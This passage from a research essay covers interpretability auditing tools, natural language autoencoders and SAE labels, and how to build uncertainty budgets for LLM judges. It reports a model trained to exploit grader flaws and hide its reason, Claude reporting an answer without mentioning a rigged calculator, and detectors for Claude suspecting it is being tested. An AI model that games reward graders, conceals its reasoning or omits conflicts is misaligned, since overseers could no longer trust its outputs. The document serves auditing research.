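Finding the faulty examples shows that the lead was worth following, but it doesn't prove that they caused the switching. Testing that would require retraining the model without them. To estimate how often such leads succeed, researchers would have to record every hypothesis they took from an NLA, including the ones that turned up nothing.

In another case, Claude had to solve a problem whose answer was 491 using a calculator rigged to return 492, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. To check, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active on the original problem, before the calculator returned anything, and it influenced the answer more than the calculator's result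 did.

The two methods have different flaws, though both depend on descriptions of what the model's activations mean. Their agreement also covers only part of the explanation, because the graph confirmed only the arithmetic. The NLA's output also included a reference to deception at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

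Auditing tasks test whether an interpreter helps someone reach a correct conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the models that grade AI answers during training. It learned about these flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 of them, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide the reason. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws.

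Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, while SAEs gave no reliable help. The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the early training data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two researchers had first graded 22 by hand and revised its instructions until its grades matched theirs. This adjusted the grader to those 22 reports but did not measure its error on others.

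The success may not come entirely from reading activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the Oxford paper. It could have recalled the paper when it processed a recipe with unexpected chocolate, even if the activation contained nothing about flawed graders. The researchers suggest that NLA training drew out knowledge already in the model.

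An NLA trained on a later layer of the same model didn't mention flawed graders, although its verbalizer would have started with the same knowledge. This counts against pure recall. A more direct test would be a blank, in which researchers give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had never seen the invented documents. If the verbalizer still named the Oxford paper, the information would have to come from the verbalizer itself.

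## Building an error budget for a chain of models

Running a verbalizer on activations from an ordinary model measures only one source of error. Anyone reporting a result such as "67% of this SAE's labels are right" has to list every source, find out how large each is, and combine them. Metrologists call the resulting table an uncertainty budget.

### How uncertainties combine

Suppose a laboratory calculates a result y from several inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. The standard guide, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), combines their uncertainties with

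u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where u is a standard uncertainty, cᵢ is how much y changes per small change in xᵢ, and r is the correlation between the errors of two inputs. The second sum covers every pair of inputs. If no errors are correlated, it is zero, and what remains is the square root of a sum of squares, as in the thermometer example. The law is an approximation that treats y as a straight-line function of its inputs over small distances.

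NIST's *Law of Propagation of Uncertainty* adds that the inputs should include anything that contributes significant uncertainty, such as different observers, instruments, samples or days. For a label score, the inputs therefore include the corpus, the sample of excerpts and the explainer, although none appears in the scoring formula.

An example from JCGM (2008) shows how ignoring correlations can understate uncertainty. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. If their errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by 0.1 × √10, or 0.32 ohms. But if the standard is wrong, all ten resistors are wrong in the same direction, so the total uncertainty is 10 × 0.1, or 1 ohm. Labels from the same scorer also share errors, so their uncertainties can't be combined as if they were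 independent.

### Correcting a judge that passes too many labels

Many links in an interpretability pipeline give a yes or a no. Let a judge be a model that decides whether a label is right. Its sensitivity, se, is the share of right labels that it passes, and its specificity, sp, is the share of wrong labels that it rejects. If p is the true share of right labels, the judge passes

q = se · p + (1 − sp)(1 − p)

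and solving for p gives the earlier correction for flagged transcripts, in its standard notation:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

In an invented example, a judge passes 700 of 1,000 SAE labels. To measure its error rates, researchers mark another 200 labels by hand and find that 120 are right and 80 are wrong. The judge passes 108 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70. Subtracting the false-positive rate (0.30) from both the pass rate (0.70) and the sensitivity (0.90), then dividing the first result by the second, gives a corrected estimate of 0.40/0.60, or 67% of labels right.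 This matches the original count, because 90% of 667 right labels and 30% of 333 wrong ones add up to 700.

The correction moves the estimate by only three points, but it affects the uncertainty much more. The coefficients in the law are 1/(se + sp − 1) for q, (1 − p)/(se + sp − 1) for sp, and −p/(se + sp − 1) for se.

| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty (points) | Coefficient | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
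|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share passed, q | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.67 | 2.4 | 25% |
| Specificity, sp | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 35% |
| Sensitivity, se | 0.90 | 2.7 | −1.11 | 3.0 | 40% |
| Corrected rate, p | 0.67 | 4.8 | | | |

The 95% interval is therefore about 57% to 76%. A researcher who ignored the judge's errors would report 70%, with an interval of 67% to 73%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates and the same sample sizes. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

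Three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 hand-marked labels. Running the judge on a million labels instead of 1,000 would only narrow the interval from ±9.4 points to ±8.2. Marking another 200 by hand would narrow it to ±7.5.

The denominator, se + sp − 1, matters most because the smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies errors in the inputs. Here it is 0.6. If it were zero, the judge would pass right and wrong labels equally often, and no correction would be possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the denominator with a confidence interval, along with the sensitivity, the specificity and the size of the calibration set.

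### Errors in the hand marks

The calculation treats the hand marks as correct. Lee and colleagues do the same, and leave disagreement between people to future work. But a person can also mistake a label that is slightly too broad for a correct one.

Suppose the people who marked the 200 labels accepted one in ten of the wrong ones and made no other mistakes. Then only 111 labels were right, and nine of the labels they marked right were wrong. If the judge treated those nine like any other wrong label, its real sensitivity was 0.95, and the corrected rate falls from 67% to 62%. If the judge also accepted all nine, the corrected rate falls to 63%. Marking more labels in the same way would not reveal the shift, because the new marks would have the same fault.

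JCGM advises correcting a known systematic effect instead of widening the interval to cover it. Here, the researchers might know only that people accept between 0% and 10% of wrong labels. The corrected rate is then between 62% and 67%, and they can report the middle, 64%. If every value in that range is equally likely, NIST's rule for the added uncertainty is half the range's width divided by √3, so 2.5/1.73 = 1.4 points. Combined with the earlier 4.8 points, this gives 5.0 points and an interval of roughly 54% to 74%.

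The range of 0% to 10% is a guess. Metrologists allow guesses in an error budget as long as they are marked as guesses. A laboratory could replace this one with a measurement by mixing in labels it knows are too broad, such as deliberately loosened descriptions of parts of a compiled network, and counting how many of those labels people accept.

### Another way to use the same marks

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates and measures the judge's average bias directly:

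p = q − (1/m) Σ (judge's verdict − hand mark)

The sum covers the m hand-marked labels, with 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". In the example, the judge passed 132 of the 200, or 66%, while people passed 60%. Subtracting this 6-point bias from 70% gives 64%.

A tuned version starts from the hand marks and gives the judge only partial weight:

p = hand-marked rate + λ · (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

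The best λ for these numbers is about 0.53, so the estimate is 60% + 0.53 × 4%, or 62%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 67% to 73% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 67% | 57% to 76% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 64% | 58% to 70% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 62% | 57% to 68% |
| Hand marks alone | 60% | 53% to 67% |

The hand marks alone give a narrower interval than the corrected judge does, so with this method the researchers would have done better to ignore the judge's 1,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat the human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

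Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction. But the proof requires the hand-marked items to be a random subset. Suppose the researchers had instead marked features that someone had already found interesting, and 80% of those labels were right. The judge would pass 78% of the marked labels, an apparent bias of −2 points, and prediction-powered inference would return 72% when the truth was 67%. The correction would still return 67%, because it needs only the judge's error rates, not the share of right labels, to carry over from the marked items to the rest. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason.

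For SAE features, random sampling seems the easy choice. Picking 200 at random from a numbered list takes no more work than picking the first 200 or the most striking ones, and it makes the tuned method safe to use.

### One calibration for several SAEs

Suppose the researchers use the same 200 hand marks to correct the judge's results for ten similar SAEs, and then average the ten rates. The ten results share one estimate of sensitivity and one of specificity, just as the resistors share a standard, so their errors are not independent. Averaging reduces only the uncertainty from sampling, from 2.4 points to 0.8. The 4.2 points from the shared estimates remain, so the average is hardly more certain than a single result. Treating the errors as independent would wrongly reduce the total uncertainty from 4.8 points to 1.5.

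Researchers can compare two SAEs more precisely if they use the same calibration of the judge for both. If the judge passes 70% of one SAE's labels and 64% of the other's, the corrected rates differ by 0.06/0.60, or 10 points. The uncertainty in that difference is about 3.6 points, because most of the calibration error cancels. It would be about 7 points with a separate calibration of the same size for each SAE.

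That gain depends on the judge having the same error rates on both SAEs. Suppose both have 60% right labels, but the second SAE's wrong labels are more plausible, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.60 instead of 0.70. The judge passes 66% and 70%, a false difference of 4 points. Correcting both with the first SAE's calibration gives 60% and 67%, so the correction has increased the error to 7 points. In general, if δ is the part of the judged difference that comes from changed error rates, the correction turns it into

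δ / (se + sp − 1)

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives this result and measures how much it matters for coding agents. The study compares successive versions of agents on 250 programming problems, where running the code's tests gives a reference answer. Three language models judged whether each solution worked, and the error rates of all three depended on the agent, even for the same problem and the same outcome. Correcting a new version's results with the old version's calibration raised the comparison's error from 3.8 points to 19.5. Part of that increase may come from noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction also magnifies.

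The judges also accepted more failed solutions when the agent was more capable. Li studied code, so this may not hold for labels. If it does, a newer explainer's wrong labels would be more convincing than an older one's, and a judge calibrated on the older explainer would overrate the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* suggests estimating se + sp − 1 separately for each model in a comparison. If the difference between the estimates is large, or its confidence interval excludes zero, the models should not share a calibration.

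### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Human labels are expensive, and for some questions nobody can provide them. Statisticians have methods for estimating the error rates of several judges from their verdicts alone.

Hui and Walter's 1980 method uses two tests and two groups of patients. Applied to labels, it would need two judges and two SAEs with different shares of correct labels. Each SAE's labels fall into four groups: those passed by both judges, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four proportions add up to 1, so each SAE provides three independent proportions, or six in total. The unknowns are each judge's sensitivity and specificity and each SAE's share of correct labels. These also number six, so one can solve for all of them, provided the judges do better than chance.

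Dawid and Skene's 1979 method suits larger panels. It takes the majority vote as a first guess at whether each label is correct. It then estimates every judge's error rates as if those guesses were right, and uses the error rates to weight the votes and make better guesses. It repeats the estimating and weighting until the results stop changing.

In their basic form, both methods assume that the judges' errors are independent given whether the label is right. Suppose two SAEs have 100 labels each, of which 60 are right for the first and 20 for the second. Two judges pass every right label and the same quarter of the wrong ones, all of them too broad. They therefore pass 70 labels from the first SAE and 40 from the second, and never disagree. Hui and Walter's equations then have an exact solution in which both judges are perfect and the shares of right labels are 70% and 40%, although the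 true shares are 60% and 20%.

Dawid and Skene's method can fail in a similar way because it assumes that judges make errors independently. If two of three judges are versions of one model, they outvote the third when they make the same mistake, and the method attributes the mistake to the third judge. Kohli's nine judges are far from meeting this assumption, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.39.

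Later versions of these methods include terms for dependence. But with two judges and two SAEs, the existing terms already use all six numbers, so each new term needs another judge, another SAE or an outside assumption. Checking by hand a few of the labels that both judges passed may help more. In the example, 30 of those 110 labels are wrong, so a random sample of 20 would contain five or six wrong labels on average, enough to rule out the solution with perfect judges.

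### Fifty chances for a false alarm

Anthropic's measurements of whether Claude suspects it is being tested depend on a verbalizer, a grading model, and a rule that flags a transcript if any of its 50 explanations expresses suspicion. Two of the researchers labeled 186 explanations by hand to check the grader, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that its labels matched theirs on 97%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is roughly 93% to 99%.

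Even when a model and humans agree on most predictions, the scores computed from those predictions can contain large errors. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, reports that GPT-5-mini and human annotators agreed on 97.3% of predictions about whether a feature was active, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74 across 30 features. Each annotator made 450 predictions, or about 15 per feature, so a single disagreement can move a feature's score by almost 7 points.

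For the evaluation-awareness readings, the rule about 50 tokens has a larger effect. If f is the chance of a false alarm at one token of a clean transcript, and errors at different tokens are independent, the chance of flagging the transcript is

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

| False alarms per token | Clean transcripts flagged, independent errors | Clean transcripts flagged, all 50 tokens wrong together |
|---|---|---|
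| 3% | 78% | 3% |
| 1% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |

Agreement of 97% is compatible with every row, because the five or six disagreements could be false alarms, misses or both. Even if all 186 explanations had come from clean transcripts and the grader had made no mistakes, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean explanations with no errors. Chemists have the same difficulty with yes-or-no tests. The announcement of the *Eurachem/CITAC guide on assessing the performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis* warns that measuring the false results of a selective method can take more experiments than is feasible.

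The 50 coding sessions provide a better check because they test the whole chain at once. The rule flagged two of them, or 4%. This implies a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per token if errors were independent, and 4% if all 50 tokens in a session were right or wrong together. The actual rate is probably in between, because tokens from one transcript share a subject and explanations for neighbouring tokens often repeat the same claims. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, which also suggests that errors cluster by subject. A rate of 1% per token would produce the observed 4% if the 50 tokens were equivalent to about four independent ones.

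We can correct the result for a new set of transcripts without settling this, because the correction uses the false-alarm rate for whole transcripts. But with only 50 sessions, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Suppose the rule flags 20% of an evaluation's transcripts and catches 90% of the aware ones. Uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone would then put the true share of aware transcripts anywhere from 8% to 22%. If the rule flagged 20 of 500 clean sessions instead, the range would be about 17% to 20%. Both ranges assume that Claude never suspected a test in the coding sessions, and that false alarms are as common in evaluations as in ordinary coding.

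The same arithmetic applies to misses. If Claude's suspicion shows at only 30 tokens of a 3,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them 39% of the time. Real suspicion at 1% of tokens therefore flags the same proportion of transcripts as a 1% false-alarm rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. Publishing how many of the 50 explanations expressed suspicion in each transcript would show whether a flag came from one explanation or many.

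### When a calibration expires

An interpreter's calibration can stop being valid when the subject model, the explainer or the scorer changes. Dingeto found that probes that had worked well on a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations but had moved. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases without any labelled examples. Rotating the activations, a simpler correction, recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. Dingeto concludes that anyone who monitors a model during training needs an explicit recalibration procedure.

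Finished models change too, since companies and users fine-tune them for particular jobs. Training a new verbalizer for every copy would be expensive, so it matters whether the original still works. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's four released verbalizers, unchanged, to twelve copies of their subject models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions.

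The experiment also had a good control: positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a model. At these positions, the explanations included the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizers therefore extracted something from the activations that was not in the text. But an auditor still shouldn't trust a single mention, and counting how often each word appears would be much safer. If a wrong word appears at 2.8% of positions and errors are independent, it has a 76% chance of appearing at least once in 50 explanations.

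Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the same verbalizers by how well their text could be turned back into activations. On lightly fine-tuned copies, the fraction of variance explained fell noticeably only for the largest of the four models. High reconstruction does not show that the claims are true, as the experiment with false summaries made clear, so this is weaker evidence than the secret words. The researchers also define a measure that could help to set a range of validity:

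shift = average of (activation in the copy − activation in the original)² / σ²

where σ² is the usual variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning left the activation alone, and a shift of 1 means that it moved the activation about as far as a change of prompt would. A laboratory could state the largest shift at which it had tested a verbalizer, much as a thermometer's certificate states a range of temperatures. No one seems to have established what the limit should be.

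Scorers are harder to control, because most researchers rent them from companies that update or withdraw models. During Li's study, a provider stopped returning verdicts from one of the four judges, leaving three for the main analysis. A replacement may also score differently. When *C²R* rescored its labels with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, the correlation with the old scores was above 0.81 for every SAE method. That is high enough to compare averages, but at 0.81, about a third of the variation in one set of scores is unrelated to the other.

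The usual safeguard is to keep a fixed set of hand-marked items and run every new version of the scorer on it. Suppose a new version gets 12 items wrong that the old one got right, and 2 right that the old one got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the laboratory should recalibrate. Li points out that such a set can only detect a change in the scorer. It can't detect new mistakes on a new model's outputs, because those outputs are not in the set. Each new explainer or SAE therefore needs some fresh hand marks, even if the scorer has not changed.

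### The budget

The law of propagation requires every source of error to be in the same units, but the published figures aren't directly comparable. Some are percentages of wrong claims, some are correlations, and some describe different models. A laboratory that wants to report the share of correct labels would have to measure how far each source moves that share. For example, it could repeat the whole procedure with five draws of excerpts. If the corrected rate had a standard deviation of 6 points from draw to draw, the average of the five would have a standard deviation of 6/√5, or 2.7 points. Adding this in quadrature to the 5.0 points from the judge and the hand marks gives a total of 5.7 points.

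JCGM asks laboratories to list every component of uncertainty, explain how they evaluated it, and give enough detail for someone else to update the result later. The table lists the main components for an interpreter and the best published indication of their size.

| Source of error | Published size | Does averaging reduce it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition of a correct label | GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on 45% of texts where the concept was partly present (Puri and colleagues) | No | State the cut-off and range of inputs, then repeat with others |
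| Choice of corpus | 15% of features never active in one corpus, 1% in another (Paulo and colleagues) | Only across different corpora | Repeat with other texts and longer passages |
| Draw of excerpts | Intraclass correlation of −0.08 to 0.35 between draws (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*) | Yes, over draws, but not over features | Repeat with at least five draws |
| Wrong labels from the explainer | 38% of 50 labels rejected by hand (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | Only errors that explainers don't share | Test on units with known labels |
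| False claims from a verbalizer | 36% of thematic claims and 76% of details unsupported for Opus 4.6 (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Partly, since true claims recur more often | Compare with the source text, or plant a known fact |
| Giveaways in test items | A rule that ignored the label scored 0.97, against 0.84 for language models (Chen, on fuzzing) | No | Run shuffled labels and rules that ignore the label |
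| Errors that judges share | Nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones (Kohli) | Only down to the shared part | Test the panel on items with trusted answers |
| Errors in hand marks | 13% on clear visual concepts (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Yes for slips, no for shared misreadings | Mix in items with known answers |
| Flagging on any of many tokens | 4% of coding sessions flagged (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | No, more tokens make it worse | Run the whole chain on several hundred clean transcripts |
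| Reference models unlike real ones | Gemini tied with Claude on a benchmark but trailed by 0.70 on Llama (Khan and colleagues) | No | Compare interpreters on several kinds of standard |
| Change in the subject model | Probes near chance after 1,500 training steps (Dingeto) | No | Rerun fixed texts after every update |
| Calibration reused on new outputs | Comparison error up from 3.8 to 19.5 points (Li) | No | Hand-mark a random sample of the new outputs |
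| Replacement of the scorer | Correlation above 0.81 between old and new scores (*C²R*) | No | Keep a fixed set of hand-marked items |
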